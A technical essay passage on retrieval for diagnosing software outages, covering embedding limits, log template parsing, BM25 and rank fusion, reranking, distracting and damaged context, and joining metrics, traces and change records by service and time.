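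Numbers in tables are even harder to find. Akarsu and colleagues sampled 100 failed searches and attributed 73 to table structure. A question about net income in 2019 matches a table poorly when "net income" labels a row and "2019" labels a column. Exported metrics have the same layout.

Near-identical lines, such as the shop's timeout messages, push everything else out of the results, and raising *k* from 5 to 100 only returns 100 copies of one fact. Even unrelated records make retrieval worse, because each one might score higher than the right record. In a preliminary test, *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) added a million web passages to a collection of scientific papers, and recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%.

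Finally, a chunk boundary can separate a fact from the words a search would match. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which platform a travel company had introduced. The retrieved chunk began one sentence after the words "online booking platform", so the model answered that the platform was not specified. Larger chunks avoid such cuts but mix topics, and a mixed chunk's embedding isn't close to any of them. In *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval*, Loghmani (2026) reorganized about 2,000 healthcare documents so that each chunk covered one topic, and retrieval accuracy rose from about 32% to 82%. Loghmani invented the method and tested it on one company's documents, so other collections will probably gain less.

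### The limit on single vectors

Better training might not be able to fix some failures. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask which sets of records a search can return at all when each record and question is a single vector of *d* numbers.

The first version of Weller and colleagues' argument used a quantity called sign rank. Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each question and a column for each record, with +1 where the record is relevant and −1 where it isn't. An embedding model fills a table of the same shape with scores. Each score is the dot product of two vectors of length *d*, so the rank of the score table (the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others) is at most *d*. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs as the relevance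 table. Weller and colleagues proved that the minimum number of dimensions needed to score every relevant record above every irrelevant one, for every question, is either the sign rank or one less. If the sign rank is greater than *d* + 1, no model with *d* dimensions can score the records this way, however it is trained.

The proof is correct, but the sign rank is small. When no question has more than *k* relevant records, it is at most 2*k* + 1, however many records the store holds. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) restates this result, which dates from 1985. Eleven dimensions would be enough for every possible set of five records, and common models have around a thousand. But this construction may separate relevant from irrelevant records by differences too small for a computer to store.

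Weller and colleagues' current version therefore requires a gap. For every possible set of *k* records out of *n*, some question must score all *k* at least 2γ above the rest. Two questions with different answer sets then have to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors cannot overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

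With a gap of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, returning any five records out of a million takes at least 27 dimensions, which is no obstacle. Their figure for any 100 records out of a million, 425 dimensions, assumes a gap that no embedding could have. Bangachev and colleagues show that the widest achievable γ for lists of *k* records is about 1/(2√*k*) in any number of dimensions, which is 0.05 for *k* = 100. They also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to come close to the widest gap in a store of *n* records, so the number needed grows very slowly as the store grows.

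Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see how real models behave. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Every question has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group. The table gives recall in percent.

| Method | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
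|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever, the best single-vector model | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8 | 4.8 |

These are terrible scores for such an easy task, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain them. S and colleagues point out that LIMIT's answers fit into five dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. The models' training seems a more likely cause, though experiments have produced different results on how much further training helps. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar questions about other items, and recall at 10 reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues trained on a random part of LIMIT itself and reported about 40%. Their test was easier because the model had seen the same kind of data with the same items.

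Wikum and colleagues came to a similar view from 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each question. These vectors gave a recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets, while the vectors that models computed from the questions rarely gave more than 50%. The higher figure is optimistic because it depends on knowing the answers, but it suggests that the right result can usually be found with the existing document vectors and that the difficulty is in turning a question into the right vector.

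Answers also overlap much more densely in LIMIT than in most collections. Weller and colleagues' measure of overlap between questions is 28 for LIMIT and below 0.6 for the four ordinary datasets they compared. A search over incident tickets doesn't need to be able to return every possible pair of tickets, so a model's LIMIT score is a poor predictor of its recall on them. I expect the closest operational match to be a configuration dump, which is also a long list of unrelated items where the question concerns only one.

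LIMIT also doesn't prove that keyword search is better in general, because its questions repeat the exact word in the answer. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embed's fell by 38.9%. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) added simple misleading documents to LIMIT, and BM25's recall at 2 dropped to 0.21.

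A model that keeps one vector per token avoids part of the problem, but it needs a much larger index. For each token of the question, the model finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up those similarities. On Wikum and colleagues' held-out LIMIT questions, a fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT reached a recall of 0.998, while a fine-tuned Qwen3 model reached 0.068. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks single vectors must be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay moderate in size.

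### One entry per log template

The cheapest remedy for 40,000 copies of a message is to store it once. Log parsers do this by separating the fixed words of a message from the parts that vary. The most common parser is Drain, which works roughly as follows:

1. Replace each token that contains a digit with a wildcard.
2. Follow a tree of fixed depth, branching on the number of tokens and then on the first few, to a small group of known templates.
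3. Compare the message with each template in the group, position by position, and compute the share of tokens that match.
4. If the best share is above a threshold, assign the message to that template and turn any differing positions into wildcards. Otherwise, start a new template.

All 40,000 messages become `<*> ERROR <*> timeout calling payment-gw`. The work grows in proportion to the number of messages. *DeepParse* (2026) notes that identical lines always get the same template, whereas a language model might give them different ones. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), Drain reduced 4,747,964 messages from the BGL supercomputer to 376 templates. *LLMLogAnalyzer* (2025) cites an accuracy of 0.99 for Drain on ten million messages from a distributed file system.

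Not all logs are this repetitive. *LogSieve* (2026) used a different kind of reduction, removing lines irrelevant to the diagnosis from software build logs. It cut 42% of lines on average, with a range from 11% to 85%.

Drain's rule about digits masks all of `checkout-7f9c`, so the name of the calling service is lost with the instance number. Applied to the change record, the rule would turn `200 -> 20` into two wildcards and erase the diagnosis, so it makes sense to parse only the logs, and to store each template with its count, its first and last times and the values it replaced. Drain is also less accurate on rare messages, and one of these may be the important one during an incident.

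### Chunks that carry their context

The search can find a runbook chunk that reads "restart the service" if the program adds the title, service and date to the chunk before computing its embedding. Sainju and colleagues put a header with the source, title and date on every chunk. They also search small chunks but give the model the complete record around each match, which in many cases restores text that a badly placed split had cut off.

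When a record has no useful fields, the program can add a summary written by a language model. Akarsu and colleagues found that such summaries raised recall at 5 with embeddings from 0.587 to 0.615. Their documents were short enough to index whole, so the gain may be larger for chunks cut from longer documents.

For the shop, a header such as "Change record, payment-gw, 2026-11-12" adds the word "change" and the date, neither of which is in the original line.

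### Keyword search and rank fusion

BM25 adds up a score for each word *t* that the question shares with a record *d*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\lvert d\rvert}{L}\right)}$$

Here *N* is the number of records, *n*ₜ the number that contain the word, *f* the number of times it occurs in this record, |*d*| the record's length and *L* the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The second factor makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of long records. Akarsu and colleagues used the usual settings, *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

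Duplicates also distort the word weights in this formula. Suppose the shop has stored 50,000 records and 40,199 of them, nearly all timeout messages, contain "payment-gw". The word's weight is 0.22, so it adds almost nothing to a record's score. After Drain merges the timeout messages into one template, 200 of the remaining 10,001 records contain the word, and its weight rises to 3.9.

Which method wins varies from one document to the next. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of Indian government regulations, three of five embedding models beat BM25 in most configurations, yet BM25 came out ahead on two of the four documents. Running both and merging the results is safer than choosing. Their scores are on different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the rank *r* of a record in each list:

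$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

Suppose the engineer asks, "Which change to payment-gw on 2026-11-12 made checkout slow?" Keyword search ranks the change record first because the record, with its new header, contains the service, the date and the word "change". Embedding search ranks the timeout template first and the change record only 20th. Keyword search ranks the template 50th because the service name is the only word it shares with the question.

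| Record | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change record | 20 | 1 | 1/80 + 1/61 = 0.0289 |
| Timeout template | 1 | 50 | 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255 |

The change record moves ahead of the template but may not come first overall, since the old certificate ticket would score 0.0315 if it ranked 2nd and 5th. Fusion also favours records with middling ranks in both lists over a record that only one method finds. A record ranked first by keyword and absent from the embedding list scores 0.0164, less than one ranked 50th in both (0.0182). Both searches therefore need to return long lists, and Sainju and colleagues take 100 candidates from each.

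Akarsu and colleagues provide the largest recent comparison. The table gives recall at 5.

| Method | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of an answer invented by a model | 0.544 |
| Embeddings | 0.587 |
| Embeddings, with three rephrasings of the question | 0.640 |
| BM25 | 0.644 |
| Rank fusion, repeated with a new question if the results look poor | 0.658 |
| Rank fusion | 0.695 |
| Rank fusion, with a summary added to each document | 0.717 |
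| Rank fusion, then reranking | 0.816 |

Rank fusion scored 5 points higher than BM25 and 11 points higher than embeddings. Lowering its constant from 60 to 10 raised recall to 0.716, and averaging the BM25 and embedding scores with equal weight did slightly better, at 0.726. The constant of 60 is therefore a convention that operators should test on their own data.

The evidence from operational records is more limited. Mușetoiu's system improved from 62% to 81% on an internal test after gaining fused search and a rule that sends certain questions to certain kinds of record, but the test has only 21 questions. Sainju and colleagues compared fusion with BM25 on 50 questions about their facility's logbooks, work requests and chats. Recall at 10 was 67.3% with BM25 and 70.4% with fusion, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A model wrote the questions from the records, which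 favours keyword search such as BM25 because the questions reuse the records' wording.

Operators rarely have to build fused search themselves. *PILLAR* (2026) lists Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Weaviate and Azure AI Search as products that include it, though many simple pipelines still use embeddings alone.

### Reranking

Reranking gave the largest improvement in Akarsu and colleagues' comparison, 12 points over fusion alone. Their reranker, from Cohere, had been tested on financial text before its release, and it may help less with logs. They gave it 50 candidates. They report a drop to 0.458 with only 20 and attribute it to missing documents, but the right document was among the first 20 fused results for 87.7% of questions, so the 0.458 is probably a mistake.

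In Sainju and colleagues' tests, the reranker was the only component with a statistically reliable effect. Replacing it with a language model that scored each record's relevance cut the share of essential facts in the answers by 32.8 percentage points. Because they replaced the reranker rather than removing it, part of that loss may come from the language model scoring records poorly.

A model that processes the question and the records together also avoids the limits of single vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions from the small version of LIMIT at once, and it answered them all correctly. Incidents are harder because a reranker that ranks by topic will still put the certificate ticket above the change record.

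### Filters on time and service

A fixed pipeline can filter on service and time just as an agent can. The shop would then have perhaps one or two candidates, so the ranking would hardly matter. The database has to filter before it ranks. If it takes the five most similar records first, it will then discard all five tickets and return nothing.

A filter can also exclude the answer completely, which a poor ranking does not. It would miss a change logged in local time or under another name for the service, or a change to the database that payment-gw depends on. Sainju and colleagues' system converts phrases like "last week" into dates and searches again with a wider range if it finds no records. But the wider search would not run if the filter blocked the real change and let through an irrelevant one.

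### Rewriting the question

Alert text is a poor query for finding a cause, but rewriting it can improve the search. The simplest method is to search with several phrasings and merge the results. In Akarsu and colleagues' tests, this raised recall from 0.587 with embeddings alone to 0.640. They call the benefit negligible because the method only matched BM25, but it searched with embeddings, so embeddings alone are the fairer baseline.

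Another method, HyDE, has a model invent an answer, then searches for records that resemble it. This made results worse because the model made up plausible financial figures. In the shop's case, the model might invent a paragraph about an expired certificate, and the search would return the old ticket.

It seems better to rewrite the query based on what is missing from the retrieved text. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) has a model list the facts an answer requires, check the retrieved text against the list and write new queries for the gaps, up to three times. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, this scored 0.453 for overlap with the reference answers, against 0.370 for the best earlier iterative method. In the shop, the first search would confirm the timeouts but not show what changed beforehand. "What changed beforehand"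 would then be a much better second query than the alert. An agent with direct access to the telemetry can follow the same steps with exact queries.

### Training the retriever on past incidents

An operator with thousands of resolved tickets can also fine-tune the embedding model. Mușetoiu did this on a laptop, using 4,835 pairs that each matched a user's complaint with the ticket's resolution. Recall at 10 for new complaints rose from 0.663 to 0.850. This is far better than the results on BRIGHT, probably because support problems recur, so new complaints resemble old ones.

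The same training lowered recall on the agency's procedures from 0.881 to 0.849, and nobody noticed until Mușetoiu built a separate test for them. Adding questions about the procedures written by a local model recovered the loss. Training on the shop's old tickets would strengthen the link between payment-gw timeouts and expired certificates, so a test set for the retriever should include incidents with new causes.

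## Irrelevant, misleading and damaged context

Even when a search finds the change record, it also returns other records that can lead the model to a wrong answer. This material is usually called "noise", but the word covers three things that cause different problems. Text unrelated to the question mainly makes the input longer. A distractor resembles the question but leads towards a wrong answer. Damaged text is what remains of a record after a program has cut off a line, misread a scan or dropped a field.

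The old ticket about the expired certificate is a distractor because it describes the same symptoms and gives a definite cause that is wrong today. One timeout line is evidence because it shows which call is failing and when, but the other 39,999 repeat it and act much like unrelated text. The change record would be damaged if an export dropped its arrow and turned `200 -> 20` into `200 20`, because a reader could no longer tell which number is current.

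### Unrelated text and distractors

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave a model 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. They supplied the Wikipedia passage containing each answer and put other passages before it. These were either distractors, the highest-ranked search results that did not contain the answer, or unrelated passages, chosen at random from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters.

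| Passages added | Distractors | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

One distractor lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 14 points. A few unrelated passages also lowered it, but with 14 of them the model did slightly better than with the right passage alone. The gain was larger in a more realistic test, where the model received four search results that might not contain the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, and even sentences made of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the input with random ones.

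But the gain depended on where the random passages were placed. Putting 18 of them between the right passage and the question lowered accuracy to 34.7%.

The gain from adding random passages also depended on how the experiment asked for answers. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and then changed the set-up one part at a time. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the program cut off every answer after 15 and sent plain text to models that expected a chat format. Under these conditions, Llama 3 got 14.6% of the questions right from the right passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. But with the right passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and the random passages happened to make this less common.

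With a clearer prompt, the chat format and room for 100 tokens, Llama 2 and four newer small models scored between 81% and 87% when given only the right passage. Adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt wording, random passages still raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5, by 2 points, but that doesn't justify padding a model's input with random text.

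The large losses from distractors came from the same unusual set-up, so they needed a separate test.

### How distracting a record is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure distraction on a scale from 0 to 1. They give a model a question *q* and one passage *p* that does not contain the answer, and tell it to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

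$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

Amiraz and colleagues read this probability directly from open models, but anyone can estimate it for any model by running the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose the shop's engineers give a model the alert and the old certificate ticket and ask 20 times for the cause of today's timeouts. If the model declines to answer three times and names the certificate as the cause 17 times, the ticket's distracting effect is about 0.85. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its effect is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2.

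They then gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the right passage and one distractor. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor, so size gave only partial protection. These losses are smaller than Llama 2's, but they come from a single extra passage.

The most distracting passages were those the search ranked highest, and reranking made the wrong passages in the top five even more distracting. This makes sense because a wrong record has to look very much like a right one to get past a good search. A better search therefore returns fewer wrong records, but those that remain, like the certificate ticket, are harder to recognise.

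A passage can mislead even if it denies the wrong answer. In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". It was given the right passage, about *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another that called *Smokey and the Bandit II* a popular misconception, and it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A ticket that reads "we suspected the certificate, but it was valid" could similarly lead a model to diagnose a certificate problem. Larger models are probably safer, since the distracting effect of the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage was 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

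An incidental word in the retrieved text can be enough to produce an unsupported answer. Leung and colleagues asked a model which stock exchange a company was listed on, but their documents did not include this information. The retrieved chunks mentioned New York for other reasons, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

Operators can run the distraction test reliably only on closed incidents. Amiraz and colleagues could exclude passages that contained the right answer because they already knew it. During an outage, operators don't yet know the cause, so they can't tell whether the certificate ticket is a distractor. The same ticket could be the most useful record in the store the next time a certificate expires.

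### Longer inputs

Unrelated text may also do harm just by making the input longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but academic work from the same year supports it.

A model might do worse on a long input because it can't find the relevant text, or because it finds it but reasons less well. To distinguish these explanations, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice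 problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%.

Blank spaces used as filler also lowered many scores, but the effect varied widely. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 on the multiple-choice questions. The 68-point drop looks more like an odd effect of the blanks themselves than a general effect of length.

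Those models are now old, and results for current ones are mixed. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over graphs (networks of linked items) in inputs padded with material such as essays, code or Wikipedia text. As inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. The fall was not statistically significant, possibly only because the test had too few questions to confirm it. The kind of padding made little difference.

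*General Decision Models* (2026) reports a clearer drop in accuracy with much shorter inputs. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, was right 93.5% of the time with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% with around 20,000. However, the longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder. Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input. Llama 2 had the same weakness in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment. It scored 37.8% with the right passage next to the question, 23.5% with it at the far end and 18.0% with it in the middle of 18 distractors. Putting the most promising records last, beside the question, requires no extra computation.

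Task difficulty seems to matter more than input length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens, but every model's score collapsed when the tasks became harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that the best models score close to the maximum on RULER, the standard test of long inputs, but not on OOLONG-synth, a newer one. It also warns that a long input can contain more items than one model can track. A current model would therefore probably find one change record in a very long input, but it might miscount the timeouts per service, which a short program would count correctly.

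### Damaged text

Logs lose text when a collector cuts off long lines. Tickets and plant manuals lose text when optical character recognition (OCR) software has to read them from a screenshot or a scan. The controlled experiments are about scans and OCR.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, asked 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images from manuals, contracts, newspapers and other documents. Small open models scored 36.1 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers when given perfect text, and 31.1 (14% lower) when given text from the best OCR system. The team then deliberately damaged the text. Severe misreading of characters cut the performance of most search methods and models by nearly half, and embedding search was no more robust than keyword search. Changes in formatting, such as stray bold marks or a different notation for tables, did much less harm and mainly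 affected questions about tables, formulas and charts.

The number of wrong characters in OCR output is a poor predictor of the harm to a model's answers. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten OCR systems on 570 difficult industrial documents. One contract set a delivery time of 60 days, with an earlier figure of 90 struck out. The OCR got every character right but lost the line through the old figure, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model's answer attributed the confusion to drafting errors. The shop's change record would cause the same confusion if it lost its arrow.

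On documents where the styling affects the meaning, as in that contract, the OCR systems averaged 82.9% accuracy, but only 52.8% of the answers were right. On pages with watermarks, OCR accuracy was similar, at 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were right because the surrounding text made up for the misread letters. Identifiers and settings can't be recovered this way, since a reader can guess the missing letter in "certif_cate" but not the missing character in `8c_f`.

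A model may also replace damaged text with a plausible value without saying so. In an example from *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), OCR turned the date on a receipt from 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", and Qwen2.5-7B gave the date as 7/02/2018. Similarly, a change time cut to `14:0` could become 14:09 in the answer, which would put the change after the first timeouts and appear to rule it out as their cause.

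Using a language model to repair damaged text works well on ordinary prose. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced OCR errors in old newspapers. It is riskier for technical records. Mușetoiu tried a small vision model on scanned workflow diagrams, and the model invented plausible steps that were not in the diagrams. Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, returned the right labels in no particular order, which was good enough for search. Mușetoiu also added a header to each scanned text, giving the text's origin and limitations as a warning to the model.

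Giving the model the page images doesn't solve the problem either. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of the OCR text, its average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%.

### When similar incidents help

Old incidents can also improve a model's answers. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested this on real logs with a simpler task than diagnosis, in which a model decided whether five consecutive log lines showed an anomaly. The 600 incidents came in equal numbers from a supercomputer (BGL), a large cluster (Thunderbird), a distributed file system (HDFS) and a cloud platform (OpenStack), and half of each set was anomalous. Adding the three most similar past incidents and their correct labels to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 from 0.566 to 0.695.

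F1 can make a useless model look respectable. A model that labels everything as an anomaly has a recall of 1 and, with half the incidents anomalous, a precision of 0.5. This gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.667,$$

which is better than Claude's score without the past incidents. Patel and colleagues therefore also report the predicted-positive rate, the share of incidents that a model labels as anomalous. They treat a result as degenerate if this rate is below 0.15 or above 0.85. Without past incidents, Mistral-Small had a rate of 1.000 on OpenStack, so it had called every single incident an anomaly.

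The table shows Claude's results without and with the past incidents. The share of right decisions follows from the other two figures.

| Log set | F1 | Predicted-positive rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.704 → 0.938 | 0.920 → 0.567 | 58% → 93% |
| Thunderbird | 0.735 → 0.920 | 0.860 → 0.587 | 64% → 91% |
| OpenStack | 0.216 → 0.337 | 0.180 → 0.173 | 47% → 55% |
| HDFS | 0.261 → 0.342 | 0.113 → 0.240 | 55% → 51% |
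| All | 0.566 → 0.695 | 0.518 → 0.392 | 56% → 73% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from BGL and Thunderbird. On HDFS, F1 rose but accuracy fell to about chance. An HDFS label applies to a block of data whose log lines may be scattered, so a five-line window can contain only part of the evidence, and past incidents can't supply the rest.

The gains on BGL and Thunderbird may come partly from copying. The search excluded the incident itself but not its near-duplicates, and these logs can be extremely repetitive, as BGL's small number of templates shows. If a retrieved incident consists of the same messages from a few seconds earlier, its label gives away the answer. Patel and colleagues did not compare the model with a program that copies the label of the most similar incident, so we can't tell how much the model adds.

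The similarity of the examples seems to matter. Using the same two examples for every question pushed Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small towards calling almost nothing anomalous on HDFS and OpenStack, with predicted-positive rates as low as 0.016. With similar incidents as examples, seven of the eight combinations of these two models and the four log sets stayed out of the degenerate range, compared with two of eight with no examples. The longer prompts raised Claude's cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 incidents, which is still cheap.

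The models also wrote a root cause and a remedy for each incident, but nobody scored those answers. This is a serious gap because the same record can help with one question and mislead on another. The shop's old ticket, for example, is a good reason to call the timeouts an anomaly but points to the wrong cause.

### What it costs to remove noise

The simplest way to reduce noise is to retrieve fewer records, but this also removes evidence. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, BM25 placed a passage containing the answer among its first ten results for 66.6% of questions and among its first four for 52.4%. Llama 2 answered 24.5% of the questions correctly when given ten results and 20.3% when given four, so the benefit of the extra evidence outweighed the harm from the extra distractors.

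A filter starts with a long list of records and drops every one that scores below a threshold, which can remove evidence the model needs. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the model was asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, but the filter dropped the passage that mentioned the eight-year one, so the model named the defendant who had received four years.

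Corrective RAG, which Yan and colleagues published in 2024, grades the retrieved passages before the generator uses them. If at least one gets a high grade, the pipeline keeps the relevant parts of the passages. If all the grades are low, it discards the passages and searches the web instead. If the grades are in between, it keeps the relevant parts and also searches the web. This takes an extra model and sometimes an extra search. For the shop, the second search would have to cover its own systems, since the web has no record of CHG-20817. Searching again doesn't always help. In Akarsu and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the recall of rank fusion.

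Both methods depend on judging relevance, and during an incident the decisive record may not look relevant. Suppose payment-gw logged a single line, `WARN pool 20/20 in use, 143 waiting`. This line connects the pool change to the timeouts. But a filter that compares each line with the alert will rank it below 40,000 timeout messages, and a filter that drops rare messages will delete it. A relevance grader would probably also rate the certificate ticket highly. Merging the duplicates into templates first is safer because it keeps one line of each kind.

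Compression shortens records instead of dropping them. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence from a long input and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence, which raised its score on RULER by up to 4 points. This requires a second call to the model, which can't use any evidence it failed to recite. Rewriting records is more dangerous than copying from them. When Mușetoiu had a local model condense groups of similar tickets into repair instructions, 23 of the 41 results contained destructive database commands that weren't in any of the tickets. Mușetoiu discarded them and had the program copy the commands unchanged from one typical ticket, so the model wrote only the surrounding explanation.

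Models can also be trained to ignore distractors. In RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), each training example combines a question with several distractors, and only some of the examples include the passage with the answer. The model learns to write out its reasoning and quote the passage it relies on. Amiraz and colleagues tested a similar recipe with 800 questions and the hardest distractors they could find, leaving the right passage out of half the examples, and compared it with training on ordinary reranked search results. On new questions whose passages lacked the answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% after the harder training and 19.9% after the ordinary training. When the right passage was present, it scored slightly lower after the harder training, at 59.8% compared with 63.2%.

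Operators may not want the larger of these two effects. When no passage contained the answer, the model had to answer from memory, so the training rewarded it for answering without evidence. That is useful for trivia, but in an outage it produces confident guesses about causes such as certificates. Operators who use this kind of training should change the target answer in those examples to a statement that the records do not show the cause.

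## Combining text, measurements, traces and system maps

Much of the evidence in an outage isn't text. A search can rank tickets and runbooks by how well they match a question, but it can't rank a latency reading of 4,000 ms that way. The reading matters because the usual figure is 180 ms, the slow calls go to payment-gw, and someone changed payment-gw three minutes earlier. Each of these facts links one record to another, and an index that stores every record as a separate text loses those links.

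### What a text index loses

A metric has meaning only against its baseline, the range that is normal for it. A common way to make the comparison is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations σ a reading *x* lies from its usual average μ:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An agent that compares metrics only by the size of their jumps can blame the wrong one. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this with real telemetry. It blamed a network-error counter that is always noisy under load, when the cause was a container whose processor (CPU) use had risen modestly from almost nothing. Suppose an error counter averages 500 with a standard deviation of 400 and jumps to 1,500, while a container's CPU use averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and climbs to 40%. The counter's jump is larger, but its z-score,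 the number of standard deviations above average, is only 2.5, while the container's is 38.

A drop in a metric can matter as much as a rise. In the inventory service failure that Bi and colleagues followed, requests to the service fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. NSigma, a statistical method that ranks metrics by their highest z-score, placed this metric second to last out of 373 metrics because its z-score was negative.

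A trace is a tree of spans, each of which records one call and the identifier of the call that caused it. Suppose a slow payment spends 3,600 ms in payment-gw, and its database query takes 8 ms of that. The other 3,592 ms passed inside payment-gw, so the database is fast and the request was probably waiting to reach it. You need both spans to see this, and a program that splits traces into chunks may separate them.

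Services that call one another form a graph, and faults spread along its links. A fault in a shared machine also spreads, slowing down everything that runs on it.

### Joining records by name and time

A join, a database operation that matches rows from different tables by the values they share, can restore these links. For the shop's incident it takes four steps:

1. Map every name to one service. `checkout-7f9c` becomes checkout, and both `PaymentGateway` and `pgw-prod` become payment-gw.
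2. Convert every time to UTC. The metric's 1794492300 becomes 14:05:00 on 12 November 2026.
3. List the services that checkout calls, using the traces.
4. Select all changes to checkout, or to any service on that list, in the hour before the alert.

The third step is necessary because the slow service is checkout and the change was to payment-gw, so a search for changes to checkout alone returns nothing. As a query, the last two steps look like this:

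```sql
SELECT time_utc, service, detail
FROM changes
WHERE time_utc BETWEEN '2026-11-12 13:05' AND '2026-11-12 14:05'
  AND (service = 'checkout'
       OR service IN (SELECT callee FROM calls WHERE caller = 'checkout'));
```

Running the same filter over the other tables, with the window extended to 14:10, gives a short timeline. It includes payment-gw's logged warning about its pool, with a timestamp invented for this example.

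| Time (UTC) | Service | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | payment-gw | Change record | Pool reduced from 200 to 20 |
| 14:04:31 | payment-gw | Log | 20 of 20 connections in use, 143 requests waiting |
| 14:05:00 | checkout | Metric | p99 latency 4,000 ms, usually 180 ms |
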